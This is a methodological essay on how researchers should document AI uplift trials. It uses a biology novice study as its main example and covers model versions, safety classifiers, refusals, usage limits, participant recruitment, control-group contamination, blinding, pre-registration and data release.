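Researchers need to document scaffolding as they would any other research software, giving its name, version number, prompts, tools and any limit on time or steps. An update can change all of these while the model stays the same, so the scaffolding and the model need separate entries in the record. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) prevented such changes in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* by freezing their pipeline while they ran 465 sets of code changes through a team of five AI agents. They also registered a hash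 of every prompt, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. Their study had no human participants, but an uplift team could do the same with its system prompt and scaffolding.

*Frontier Lag* tries to show how much an AI system's configuration can matter, using a coding benchmark. Starting from a published score of 80.8%, the audit applies nine downgrades, such as less reasoning and no tools, and arrives at 9.9%. This is weak evidence because six of the nine steps are estimates and the three measured ones also involve a change of model, so nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from the configuration. The audit also cites tests by METR in which better settings and tools mattered more than a newer model version on some tasks.

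### Safety classifiers and refusals

For each model, the record should state whether safety classifiers were on and who could change them. It should also explain what participants saw when a classifier was triggered. An app might show a refusal, cut an answer short or pass the question to a different model, and a beginner might not notice the switch.

Models also learn to refuse during post-training, so turning classifiers off does not stop refusals. Researchers should therefore count refusals whether classifiers are on or off. Suppose a trial finds no uplift on a sensitive task. If the model refused half the participants' questions, the result may be evidence that its safeguards worked, but if it answered all of them, the answers were probably wrong or hard to use. Readers need the count to tell which explanation is more likely, and the two have very different implications for a company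 deciding whether to relax its safeguards.

### Usage limits and free choice of model

The record should include the AI system's usage limit, what happened when participants reached it, and how many did. Researchers can easily forget usage limits because they rarely reach them, but a participant who sends 60 messages in a morning might. The app may then stop answering or switch to a weaker model until the limit resets. This happens most often to the participants who rely on the AI most.

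When participants can choose between models, the trial measures the effect of having access to all of them and can't show which model helped most. If participants who preferred Claude did better than those who preferred Gemini, they might have had better help, or they might have been more experienced users who had already formed an opinion. Only randomly assigning participants to a particular model would separate these explanations. Researchers can still report how much participants used each model, as long as they present it as a description of behaviour.

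### The Active Site record

Hong and colleagues describe AI access in more detail than a product name would give. When the trial began on 26 June 2025, participants in the AI arm could use Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and GPT-4. The researchers chose these model families for their scores on biology benchmarks. Participants could switch between models or use several at once, but the team blocked models from other companies. GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. Safety classifiers were off.

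The team also measured use in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. OpenAI's models accounted for 41.7% of the tokens, Gemini 2.5 for 32.6% and Claude for 25.7%. Individual totals ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million, and two people left within 48 hours without using the models. Tokens are a rough measure of help because a wordy model produces more of them for the same question, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73).

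Somebody who wanted to set up the same AI arm would still have many questions after going through the paper's methods, tables and appendices:

- Which exact versions did participants use? The paper has no snapshot identifiers, and its table of permitted models describes each family as "inclusive but not limited to" one example.
- Did participants use the companies' apps or an API? They opened the models from a custom homepage in a browser. The trouble with exporting files from Claude suggests apps, but the paper doesn't settle it.
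- What were the reasoning and sampling settings, and could participants change them?
- Was there a system prompt, and was memory on?
- Apart from image upload, which tools were available?
- How did the three companies turn their classifiers off, and did they do it in the same way for the models that arrived in August?
- How often did the models refuse?
- Were there usage limits?

Even the timing of GPT-5's arrival is slightly unclear. The methods section gives 7 August and calls it day 28, while a figure caption puts it in week 5. In fact, 7 August was the start of week 7. "Day 28" probably means the 28th session, since counting back from the last of the trial's 39 sessions, on 22 August, makes 7 August session 28. The caption's writer may have read it as the 28th calendar day.

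The trial's pre-registration appendix may contain some of these details, but it probably doesn't identify the August versions, because the team registered the trial before participants started. The original team could probably provide the rest in one page after a few emails to the companies, whose staff helped with the study. This would be much harder for a replicator.

### When the system changes during a study

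The effect of an update on the estimate depends on who receives it. Imagine a trial in which each person spends one afternoon on a task, and 20% of the control group succeeds. With the old version of the AI, 30% succeed, so the uplift is 10 percentage points. With the new version, 50% succeed and the uplift is 30 points. If a share *p* of the AI arm gets the new version, and those people are typical of the arm, then

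estimated uplift = *p* × 30 + (1 − *p*) × 10

| Situation | Success in the AI arm | Estimated uplift |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 30% | 10 points |
| Update reaches all accounts when half the AI arm has taken part | 40% | 20 points |
| Update reaches 30 of the 100 people in the AI arm | 36% | 16 points |
| New version from the start | 50% | 30 points |

In the second row, the company updates every account at once. The estimate of 20 points is a fair average over the whole trial, although neither version gives an uplift of 20 points. A team that knows the date of the update can divide the trial into two periods and compare the AI arm with the control group in each. This works only if control participants took part throughout. Each period will also have less data than the whole trial, so the separate estimates will be less certain.

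The third row is harder to handle because participants on the same day get different systems. Paskov and colleagues treat this as a threat to internal validity, since the trial no longer has one consistent treatment. The random comparison between the arms still estimates the average effect of whatever the company supplied, but unless the team logged each participant's version, nobody knows which versions that average covers. A 16-point uplift could come from a 30–70 mix of these two versions or from a single version with that uplift.

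Comparing the 30 people whose accounts the company updated with the other 70 is fair only if it chose those accounts at random, or in some other way unrelated to the people who used them. If it updated its heaviest users first, the difference between the groups would partly reflect differences between the users.

In a long trial, all participants may be enrolled when the model is updated. The formula then no longer applies, because bad advice from the old model in the second week can still cause problems in the sixth, after the new model has arrived. The Active Site trial was of this kind. New models became available to its whole AI arm, so Hong and colleagues avoided the problem in the third row, but their estimates are for a set of models that grew over the summer.

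The models added during the study probably mattered more for some tasks than for others. Participants had GPT-5 for 12 of the 39 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for five. About half of the AI arm had succeeded at cell culture before GPT-5 came out, since the median time to success was 31 days. The RNA quantification task opened only at session 23, so GPT-5 was available for 12 of its 17 sessions. The cell culture result therefore mostly reflects the models from June, while GPT-5 may have contributed much more to the RNA result. Only the conversation logs could show how much more, because that depends on who used which model for what.

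### Pinning a snapshot or letting the system update

A team can avoid most of this by pinning one snapshot until the study ends. The result then applies to an identifiable model, which another team can at least request. Paskov and colleagues report proposals that would make this easier, though all of them depend on developers' cooperation. Developers could guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study, assign identifiers to whole configurations as well as models, and let researchers access snapshots through secure environments.

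Pinning a model version has drawbacks. It often means using an API, so participants don't get the app that ordinary people use, with its memory and search. The filters may also change while the weights stay fixed. And a pinned model becomes outdated. If the Active Site team had kept its participants on the June models, by late August it would have been testing a weaker set of models than the public could use.

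Letting the AI system update during a trial keeps the trial closer to real life, but nobody can repeat the treatment exactly, because participants used a series of versions on particular dates. This mostly affects longer trials, since an experiment that takes one afternoon will probably finish before the system changes.

Whether to pin the model or allow updates should depend on the claim the team wants to make. A company deciding whether to release a particular model should pin that model. A team that wants to know what novices could do with the AI on sale in a given summer can allow updates, but it should add new models for the whole AI arm on the same day, record the date and keep running its daily test questions. Active Site's decision to add models was reasonable because its claim is about "mid-2025 LLMs", though it would have been a poor design for a claim about o3.

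With enough money, a team could do both by adding a third arm that uses an open-weight model. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* recommends an open model as a baseline because researchers can see exactly which version they have, and that version stays the same. But a third arm would need many more participants, so few laboratory trials could afford one.

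### How often papers leave these details out

No audit has covered the AI configuration in uplift studies, but three audits of other AI research suggest what to expect. *Frontier Lag* extracted details from the full text of more than 4,700 papers in medicine, coding, law, education and other fields. Korn and colleagues read 286 papers from leading software engineering conferences. The third audit, cited in *Frontier Lag*, covered 159 medical papers in top journals.

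| Detail in the paper | *Frontier Lag* | Korn and colleagues | Medical papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | – | 16.4% | 96.9% |
| Date of the test or query | 18.4% | – | 50.9% |
| Reasoning mode, where the model had one | 21.2% | – | – |
| Tool use or web access | 5.6% | – | 6.3% |
| Prompts | 71.9% (strategy) | 69.6% (word for word) | 49.1% (exact) |

The two figures for model version differ so much that the auditors probably counted different things. Korn and colleagues accepted only a specific snapshot or date. Of the papers they audited, 92.3% named the model, so those papers also did well by a looser standard. Researchers seem fairly good at reporting what they wrote or chose themselves, such as prompts, and poor at reporting what the company supplied.

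Complete records are rare. *Frontier Lag* reports that only 36 of 3,052 audited papers (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to their model. The rate rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026, but the auditors found no sign that researchers were getting better at giving dates. Studies can also fail to reproduce even when there is enough material to rerun them. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* describes a check of 18 papers that used OpenAI models and came with code or data. Only five had enough material to run, and none of those fully reproduced the original results.

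These guidelines, written by 22 researchers, separate requirements from recommendations. They require researchers to report the exact model version, the settings they configured and the date, publish their prompts, and describe any software around the model. They recommend also reporting default settings and fingerprints. If a company hides something, researchers should report what they can see and acknowledge the gap. The guidelines advise reviewers to treat a missing version as a minor correction in most cases. That seems too lenient for an uplift trial, where the version is part of the result.

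VERSIO-AI is stricter. Its 13 items cover the version, the access method, the dates, the model's place in the company's range and the comparison used. They also cover reasoning mode and effort, tools, scaffolding, prompting, sampling settings and whether the conclusion fits the evidence. The paper proposes that journals reject a submission without review if it fails any of three items: the exact version, a claim that fits the kind of model tested, and the reasoning mode. A typical paper would need about two extra sentences to comply. The checklist's separate specification has a different rule, based on the version and the date, and the two rules have not yet been reconciled.

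For uplift trials, the version and the date are the better pair to report, because the date is often the only clue to changes that the version doesn't capture. VERSIO-AI also has gaps here, as none of its item titles mentions safety classifiers, memory, usage limits or free choice between models. These gaps are understandable because the checklist is for researchers who question a model themselves, rather than those who study how participants use one.

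### A completed record

The record below covers everything in this section and would fit on one page of an appendix. The trial, company and numbers are invented. In this trial, 45 people in the AI arm used a chat app during 15 morning sessions.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models and versions | Northfield Large (northfield-large-2026-08-11), the default, and Northfield Small (northfield-small-2026-06-02) |
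| Source of the version | Identifiers in the exported conversations, which we checked every day |
| Dates of access | 14 September to 2 October 2026, during sessions only |
| Access route | Northfield Chat website, team plan, US accounts, study laptops |
| Reasoning effort | "Automatic" by default; participants chose "extended" for 38% of messages |
| Sampling settings | Company defaults, which we could not see |
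| System prompt | We added none; the company's own instructions are unknown |
| Memory | Off, with a separate account for each participant |
| Tools | Search and image upload on, code execution off; 44 people used search and 31 uploaded images |
| Scaffolding | None apart from the app |
| Safety classifiers | On, with the same settings as for the public |
| Refusals | 212 of 18,400 answers (1.2%), including answers that a classifier cut short |
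| Usage limits | 100 messages in three hours, after which the app switched to Northfield Small; four people reached the limit |
| Choice of model | Free choice between the two; Northfield Large gave 91% of answers |
| Changes during the study | A new search feature reached 19 accounts on 24 September and the other 26 by 28 September; we have a list of accounts and dates |
| Daily test questions | 20 questions, five times each, from three accounts; no clear change in refusals |
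| Still unknown | Whether the app routed some questions to other models, and whether the company changed its filters in ways our questions missed |

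## Recording the participants, the control group, the tasks and the scoring

Uplift depends on the participants, the control group, the tasks and the scoring as well as the AI configuration. A team that obtained the same models as Active Site could still reach a different result if it recruited people with more laboratory experience, let the control group email an expert, or set a stricter pass mark.

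### Why "novice" is not a replicable description

Active Site and Zhang and colleagues both tested "novices", but recruited very different people. In the Active Site study, Hong and colleagues accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in cell culture, molecular cloning or qPCR, a technique for measuring genetic material. Zhang and colleagues relied on participants' own accounts of their backgrounds. Ten of their participants came from fields such as English and philosophy, while the other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python. Some may have been new to biology but had already tested language models or practised writing prompts for them.

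A replicator needs numerical data on participants' experience. Active Site's participants filled in a questionnaire that scored their experience with each of the five tasks out of six, for a maximum of 30. The average was 5.0 in the AI arm and 4.4 in the control group. Another team could use the same questionnaire and try to recruit participants with similar scores.

Nonverbal reasoning may matter more than laboratory experience, though. In an exploratory analysis of the cell culture task, the odds of success nearly doubled with each standard deviation increase in score on a nonverbal reasoning test (odds ratio 1.91, 95% confidence interval 1.24 to 2.94). Neither biology experience nor self-reported AI experience clearly predicted success. Participants averaged about 115 on the reasoning test, higher than roughly 84% of the general population. If another team recruited equally inexperienced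 people with average reasoning scores, it would probably see fewer successes in both arms.

Because the trial excluded people with much experience, this analysis had little chance of finding that experience predicted anything. The reasoning scores mostly describe people who stayed in the study, since the 127 who took the test did so at the end.

Even simple categories need definitions. The paper's text lists 18% of participants under "humanities or other disciplines", but a table lists only 6% as non-STEM, with data missing for another 6%. The team probably classified some disciplines differently in the text and the table.

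| Vague description | What to record |
|---|---|
| Little laboratory experience | Hours of hands-on practice with each technique, and the maximum allowed |
| Basic knowledge of the subject | Score on a named test taken before assignment, and any cut-off |
| Some coursework | Number and level of relevant courses completed |
| Capable students | Score on a standard reasoning test taken before assignment |
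| Familiar with AI | Frequency of use in the past month, and score on a short practical exercise with an AI system |

Some recent studies have definitions of this kind. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026), a study of how people learn with AI, a novice is anyone who answered fewer than eight questions correctly on an initial exam. Another team can apply that rule if it has the exam. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that set both a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for its non-experts. Without a minimum, a study could fill up with people who can't follow the task, and no AI system would appear to help them much.

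### Recruitment, AI literacy and training

Reports should say where the team advertised, what it told people about the study, and how many people remained at each stage. For the study of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the researchers invited over 7,000 people, more than 2,000 registered, and 527 usable groups of participants remained after the team checked every registration by hand. Active Site advertised around Boston through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. Its participants had to be free for four hours every weekday for eight weeks, which suits students in summer but rules out most people with full-time jobs.

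AI literacy is worth measuring separately because uplift depends partly on how well people can use AI. If a later trial finds more uplift, the models may have improved, or the participants may have become better at using them. Comparable literacy scores from both trials would help to distinguish these explanations.

The team should take these measurements before it assigns people to arms, as *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends for all baseline data. After assignment, the AI arm starts to gain experience that the control group lacks. Active Site collected its "baseline" surveys at the fifth session, after people in the AI arm had had four sessions with the models. They rated AI's usefulness at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 in the control group. The gap is small enough to be chance, but it could also reflect disappointing first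 days in the laboratory. Another problem is that the questionnaire measured attitudes to AI, which are a poor substitute for skill.

A short practical exercise would be better. Participants could have 15 minutes to get a correct answer from a chatbot on a topic unrelated to the study. The task would include at least one step that the chatbot tends to get wrong, so the score would show whether participants check what they read.

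A team that collects literacy scores before random assignment can also use them to sort people by level of AI experience and randomise within each level, so that one arm doesn't get most of the expert users by chance. Active Site sorted people only by morning or afternoon session. The arms came out similar on most measures, but 12 people in the AI arm had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, compared with three in the control group. Differences like this are normal in a trial of 153 people, and a full baseline table lets readers judge them.

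Training changes participants' AI literacy, so the report should describe its length, content and timing. All Active Site participants took the four-hour AI course before random assignment. It covered prompting, image and document tools, and handling false answers, using general examples that avoided the study's tasks. Because both arms took the course, it can't explain a difference between them. One sentence in the paper describes the AI arm as having "LLM training", which readers could take to mean that the control group had none.

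Because every participant was trained, nobody can tell from this trial how untrained people would do. Hong and colleagues suspect that more training would have produced more uplift and suggest stronger and more frequent training in future studies.

### Pay and dropout

Hong and colleagues paid participants by the hour, plus a bonus for completing the protocol. They don't give the amounts or say whether "completing" meant attending or succeeding at the tasks. A bonus for attendance discourages people from leaving, while one for success makes them try harder but also makes secret AI use more tempting.

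Most of the people who did written tasks for Zhang and colleagues were staff paid by the hour, with no bonus for good answers. The researchers argue that these people had little reason to cheat. But they also had little reason to spend another two hours on a hard question, which could have lowered scores in both conditions.

Reports should give dropout separately for each arm. In the Active Site trial, 13 of 77 people in the AI arm and 12 of 76 in the control group left early or missed too many sessions. *Beyond Access* (2026), a study of students learning statistics, reports dropout of 4 of 17, 5 of 17 and 4 of 16 in its three arms, and a test that found no evidence of a difference (P = 1.000). The counts are more useful than the test, because in groups this small even 2 of 17 against 7 of 17 would give a P value of about 0.12.

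Participants can also leave the two arms at similar rates but for different reasons. Suppose ten people leave each arm. The AI arm loses people who find the work too easy, and the control group loses people who find it too hard. The dropout rates match, but the remaining groups are no longer comparable. A team can help readers check for this by publishing the baseline scores of those who left and the reasons they gave.

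### What the control group could use

The term "internet access" is as vague as "novice". Hong and colleagues list what it meant in their trial and give examples and a reason for each decision.

| Resource | Control group's access |
|---|---|
| Search engines, websites, videos, research databases, online textbooks | Yes, with AI features blocked |
| Question-and-answer sites, discussion forums, social media | Reading only |
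| Email, messaging apps, chatrooms | Blocked |
| Chatbots and other AI tools | Blocked |

Participants could read old forum discussions but couldn't post, comment or vote, so they couldn't ask an expert for help while they worked. The restriction applied to both the AI arm and the control group, so the comparison between them is fair, but a real beginner could ask strangers for advice and might do better than this control group.

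The list of permitted resources can greatly affect the results. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. If another team blocked video sites, its control group would probably do worse, and its uplift estimate could rise even if the AI was no better.

The team supplied laptops and smartphones, which participants used only during sessions, and blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network. With both blocks in place, AI tools stayed blocked if someone connected to another network or got round the device settings. Monitoring software recorded which sites and applications people used. Outside sessions, the team had to rely on rules that banned both arms from studying the tasks at home and the control group from using AI for help.

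Many everyday tools now contain AI, so blocking chatbots is no longer enough to keep a control group from using it. Search engines put AI summaries above their results. Hong and colleagues let control participants read Reddit but report blocking its AI feature that answers questions. Word processors, translation services, note-taking apps and phone assistants can also write or explain things. A report should list each permitted tool and state whether its AI features were off.

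Hong and colleagues write that they blocked "all known LLM-based tools". A replicator would want the dated block list, because new tools appear every month, and would also want to know how AI use was prevented. Zhang and colleagues had control participants avoid AI summaries by using Google's "Web" tab, which works only if people remember to click it. Their platform logged every use of its own models, but they acknowledge they can't rule out AI use elsewhere.

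Some practitioners who spoke to Paskov and colleagues proposed standard bundles of permitted tools for common settings such as academic research. These would make studies easier to compare but would need frequent updates. A bundle without AI may eventually describe a way of working that hardly anybody uses.

### How contamination shrinks uplift

Contamination occurs when control participants use the AI they were meant to go without. Active Site asked about it in an exit survey. Of the 76 people in the control group, two reported using an AI tool once, two reported occasional use (in up to a quarter of sessions), 65 answered "never", and seven gave no data. The usual summary, 4 of 76, counts the seven missing answers as "never". Among people who answered, 4 of 69 (5.8%) reported using AI.

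The wording of the question is also a little odd because, as printed, it asks whether people ever used an AI tool during the study, not just for the tasks. It is unlikely that 65 people, most of them undergraduates, avoided chatbots entirely all summer. Most of them probably thought the question was about the laboratory work, but clearer wording would have removed the doubt.

A simple example shows how much contamination can matter. Imagine a control group of 100 people in which 20% would succeed without AI. With AI, 50% would succeed, so the true uplift is 30 percentage points. Now suppose that 20 control participants secretly use AI and benefit from it as much as the AI arm does. Ten of them succeed, along with 16 of the other 80. The control group's success rate rises to 26%, and the measured uplift falls to 24 points. If *c* is the share of the control group that uses AI, then

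measured uplift = (1 − *c*) × true uplift

| Share of control group using AI | Control group's success rate | Measured uplift | Participants needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 30 points | – |
| 5% | 21.5% | 28.5 points | About 1.1 times as many |
| 20% | 26% | 24 points | About 1.6 times as many |
| 50% | 35% | 15 points | About 4 times as many |

The last column rises quickly because the required sample grows with the square of the factor by which cheating shrinks the measured effect. A team that expects a fifth of its control group to cheat would need over 50% more participants.

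Readers can recover the true 30 points by dividing the measured 24 by 0.8. This works only if the people who cheated were typical and got the full benefit. If they were mainly people who were about to fail, AI may have helped them more than average, and the correction would be too small.

In the Active Site trial, the correction makes little difference. The AI arm's advantage in cell culture was 13.6 points. If the four control participants who reported using AI had got its full benefit, the corrected figure would be 14.4, and if the seven with missing data had too, it would be 15.9. The estimate for the core workflow was slightly negative, and the correction divides it by a number just below one, so it stays negative. Contamination therefore can't explain why the trial found no uplift there, unless many people answered the survey dishonestly.

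Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested encouraging honest answers with an "amnesty" at the end of a study, when participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing pay. They also suggested removing those people from the data. That is reasonable as a second analysis, and Hong and colleagues found that leaving out the four did not change their conclusions. The main analysis should still keep rule-breakers in their assigned arms, just as it keeps people who drop out.

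Participants in the AI arm can also pass on what they learn to friends in the control group. In the student field experiment described in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (2026), the researchers tried to prevent this by putting friends who enrolled together in the same arm and accepting no more than one person from each dormitory room. An uplift team could do the same, but it should report how many groups it randomised as well as how many people, since ten friends in one arm provide less information than ten strangers.

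Active Site put the two arms of its study in separate spaces. This makes it harder for participants to share advice across arms, but a faulty machine or an untidy bench could then affect one arm more than the other. A report should describe both spaces and mention any equipment breakdowns.

### Tasks

A replicator needs the exact instructions that participants saw, including any mistakes in them. Zhang and colleagues disclose that they accidentally left out a required part of the instructions for a long virology task. Anyone who reran that task with the complete instructions would be running a slightly different study.

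Materials can change what a task measures. For the same virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the published paper that described the main method, so the task became understanding the right source instead of finding it. The control group averaged 0.582 and the AI arm 0.534, and this was the only one of eight benchmarks on which AI access didn't raise the average score. The researchers think providing the paper was the reason. The result would have been very hard to interpret if the report hadn't listed the paper among the materials.

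Active Site gave its participants much less help. They received a goal for each task but no procedure, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Apart from safety training, nobody taught them to use the equipment. They could make as many attempts as they liked during the 39 four-hour sessions. All of this belongs in the report, because handing out a written procedure would raise the success rate in both arms and leave the AI with less to add. Biology teams may have to withhold the exact wording of some tasks, but they can still state how long participants had and what kind of help they received.

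The order of tasks affects the results too. Micropipetting came first, and people who couldn't reach the required standard could move on after ten days. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, which makes the virus result hard to interpret. In the AI arm, 53 people succeeded at cell culture and 14 of them (26%) succeeded at virus production. In the control group, 42 succeeded at cell culture and 9 of them (21%) at virus production. If the control group had passed cell culture at the AI arm's rate, and the extra participants had done as well at virus production as the others, the overall six-point gap between the arms would have shrunk to between three and four points. Part of the apparent uplift in virus production may therefore be uplift in cell culture. Hong and colleagues warn that they can't cleanly separate AI's effect on individual tasks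 from the effect of these rules.

Success needs a definition that two scorers would apply in the same way without conferring. Partial progress also needs a definition, because few participants succeed at a hard task and a record of successes alone gives little information about the rest. Active Site set an intermediate milestone for each task and later also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps.

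The virus production milestone shows why readers need both definitions. In the AI arm, 14 people succeeded at the task but only 10 reached its milestone. This was possible because the milestone and the final criterion depended on different measurements, and because the team lowered the final criterion after the trial. Without the definitions, a reader would assume that everyone who succeeded had reached the milestone first.

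### Amendments to the pass marks

Hong and colleagues changed the criteria for three tasks. They give the old and new values, the timing and the reason for each change.

| Task | Change | Timing | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | Added a lower standard that let people move on to other tasks | Day 2 | Few people succeeded at first |
| Molecular cloning | Cut the minimum amount of product to a fifth | Before anyone submitted a sample | To match the capacity of the supplied kit |
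| Virus production | Cut the minimum amount of product to a fifth | After the trial, before unblinding | The team had supplied only small volumes of a key material |

Unblinding is when the people running and analysing a trial learn who was in which arm. It matters most for the change to the virus production threshold, which came after participants had finished and affected the primary outcome. Researchers who knew the assignments could have tried several thresholds and picked the one that favoured the result they wanted. Hong and colleagues didn't know the assignments when they set the new threshold, which they based on what their own staff could achieve.

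This is a good model for disclosing amendments, except that Hong and colleagues give success rates only for the lower threshold. A lower threshold can only add successes, but it may add more to one arm than to the other, even when nobody intends it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises against changing a measure during a study, and tells researchers who have to do so to publish the results under both versions. One more table row, with the success rates under the original threshold, would have shown whether the change made any difference.

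### Scoring without knowing the arm

Blinding means keeping people unaware of which arm a participant is in. An assessor who hopes that AI helps, or fears that it does, may judge a borderline sample differently after learning where it came from. Active Site took several steps to prevent this:

- The independent statistician put the list of assignments directly into the study database, which hid it from staff.
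- Each participant had a secret code for submitting samples and a made-up name, such as "Wise Wolf", for everything else.
- Two coordinators who knew the assignments collected the samples. They had no part in designing the study, assessing the samples or analysing the data.
- Staff mixed samples from both arms and assessed them in batches, so that the time of arrival didn't give the arm away.
- A separate committee of three, also blinded, decided who had attended enough to count in the second analysis.

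Laboratory instruments produced most of the measurements, so the scoring depended less on judgement. Hong and colleagues don't explain how the staff who supervised the laboratory could remain unaware of each participant's arm when the arms worked in separate spaces. A team can check its blinding by asking assessors at the end of the study to guess each participant's arm. If the blinding worked and there were two arms of equal size, about half the guesses should be right.

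Graders are much harder to blind when participants hand in written work. Zhang and colleagues found that answers from people with AI were about 38 words longer on average, and that step-by-step lists were 22 percentage points more common. A grader who has seen a few dozen answers could probably guess which ones involved AI, even with the names removed. Putting every answer into the same plain format would help a little. Rewriting the answers would hide more but could remove real improvements that came from the AI. Where possible, questions that a computer can mark are safer.

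If people do the grading, the report should include the full rubric, the number of graders per answer, their qualifications, and the way they settled disagreements. It should also include a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Suppose that two graders each pass 10 of 100 reports and agree on 90 of them. That sounds impressive, but two people who each passed 10 reports at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, gives the share of the remaining room for agreement that the graders achieved:

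kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

These graders agreed on a pass for only five reports. Low pass rates are common in uplift studies with difficult tasks, so the raw percentage agreement will often make the grading look much more reliable than it is.

For numerical scores, researchers can measure agreement between graders with the intraclass correlation, which compares the differences between participants with the differences between graders. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a minimum of 0.70. It also recommends that graders practise together beforehand and that the team later check whether the graders' standards have drifted. An AI grader needs the same checks against human graders, and researchers should report its exact version.

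### Interfaces and expectations

Participants will know when they are using an AI system. Zhang and colleagues point out that AI has no equivalent of the sugar pill a drug trial can give its control group. A fake chatbot giving useless answers would fool few people for long, and it might waste so much of their time that they did worse than people with no chatbot.

Some studies can at least avoid telling participants what the other arms receive. In the nudges experiment, the researchers didn't reveal that there were different arms until the end. This wouldn't have worked for Active Site, whose participants had all agreed to random assignment and taken a course in using AI.

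Participants know which arm they are in, so their expectations can affect how they work. Someone with AI may feel confident and try a difficult task sooner, or may relax and check less, while someone without it may feel unlucky and give up. In Active Site's surveys, people in the control group became more convinced between weeks 2 and 8 that AI would have helped them, while people who had AI became less convinced that it did. Self-reported effort averaged 5.7 in both arms in the first week, and 5.1 in the AI arm and 5.4 in the control arm in the last. These small differences are some evidence that neither arm was trying much harder than the other, although people aren't always good judges of their own effort.

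Differences in interface can also be mistaken for effects of AI. An app may include a notebook, a calculator or a way to organise files, any of which could help someone who never reads the chatbot's answers. The 33 guidelines recommend giving both arms the same screen, with the AI features switched off for the control group. This is sensible for a study of one model's abilities but less suitable for a study of a commercial product, since customers get the notebook and the chatbot together. In either case, screenshots from both arms would let readers see what differed besides the AI.

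There is a similar disagreement about participants' expectations, which Paskov and colleagues say can be treated either as a confound that distorts the comparison or as part of realistic AI use. There is a good case for the second view, because people outside a study also know when they are using AI. If confidence in a chatbot leads a beginner to attempt something they would otherwise have avoided, that is a real consequence of giving them access, and a government that wants to know what happens when a model becomes available should count it.

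Participants' expectations of how much AI will help depend on the news, advertising and what the researchers say, all of which can change while the model stays the same. This makes it harder to attribute uplift to a model's abilities or to compare studies from different years. A team can at least ask participants before assignment how much they expect AI to help, and publish the answers with the exact words used to describe the study. A team comparing two models can also give both the same interface and not tell participants which one they have. Expectations should then be similar in both AI arms, at least until participants notice that one model is better.

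## Registering the analysis and releasing data, code and conversation logs

A fully described trial can still mislead if its researchers choose the main result after seeing the data. The Active Site team had six success rates to compare, one for each of five tasks and one for the core workflow. It could include all participants or only those who attended nearly every session, and use a one-sided or a two-sided test. These choices give 24 possible P values, before counting milestones or the time people took. Registration lets outsiders see which of these the team chose in advance, and shared data and code let them calculate the others.

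The steps need to come in this order:

1. State the estimand (the exact quantity the study sets out to estimate) and the primary outcome.
2. Register the design before anyone takes part.
3. Register the full analysis plan, and write the code for it, before unblinding.
4. Log every later change, with its date and reason.
5. Run the planned analysis, and label anything extra as post hoc, meaning that the team thought of it after seeing the data.
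6. Release the data and code, with as much of the conversation logs as is safe.

### The estimand

An estimand has to be more specific than "Does AI help novices?" Active Site's primary estimand was the difference between the arms in the share of people who completed all three core tasks. It included people who left early or broke a rule, which committed the team to an intention-to-treat analysis.

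When analysing how long people took to succeed, the team instead stopped the clock when someone left, which assumes that those who left would have carried on like those who stayed. This analysis estimates what would have happened if nobody had left. A re-analyst who didn't know this might think that the two sets of results conflicted, when they are estimates of different things for the same people.

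### Two registrations and a public random number

Before participants started, the team registered the design on AsPredicted, a website that time-stamps research plans. It registered the statistical analysis plan there after the trial had begun but before unblinding. It also wrote the analysis code before unblinding.

An analysis plan is much more detailed than a typical registration. According to the Edinburgh Clinical Trials Unit's *Additional Guidance on the Contents of a Statistical Analysis Plan (SAP)* (2026), it should give full details of every planned analysis, identify all primary and secondary outcomes, and define which participants each analysis includes. Writing it late gives a team time to get these details right, but by then the team may already know how many people have succeeded overall, even if it doesn't know which arm they were in. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized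 Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter standard for independently verified studies, whose registrations must be complete before data collection. Active Site's second registration came too late to meet that standard.

The random assignment was unusually easy to audit. A program that assigns people at random starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same assignments. A dishonest researcher could try 100 seeds and keep the one that put the strongest people in the AI arm. Active Site's statistician instead took the seeds from a public randomness beacon run by NIST, the US standards agency. A beacon publishes a new 512-bit random string at regular intervals, such as once a minute. The team had registered the times of the strings it would use, so nobody could know the seeds beforehand or swap them afterwards. The assignment program is public, so anyone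 with the coded list of participants in its original order could rerun it and check every assignment.

Predictions are worth recording as well. When planning the trial, the team assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete the core workflow. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) predicted 12.0% for the control group and 27.0% for the AI arm. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The co-author who wrote about the trial for METR found the registered predictions a very useful reference point. Without them, people could easily decide afterwards that they had expected the result.

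### A change of test

The first registration specified a one-sided two-proportion z-test, which relies on an approximation that works badly when very few people succeed. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the core workflow. In the analysis plan, the team therefore replaced the z-test with Fisher's exact test, which doesn't need the approximation. They made the change before unblinding and disclosed it.

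For the primary outcome, the change hardly matters. The z-test gives a P value of about 0.64 and Fisher's test gives 0.759, so neither suggests that AI helped.

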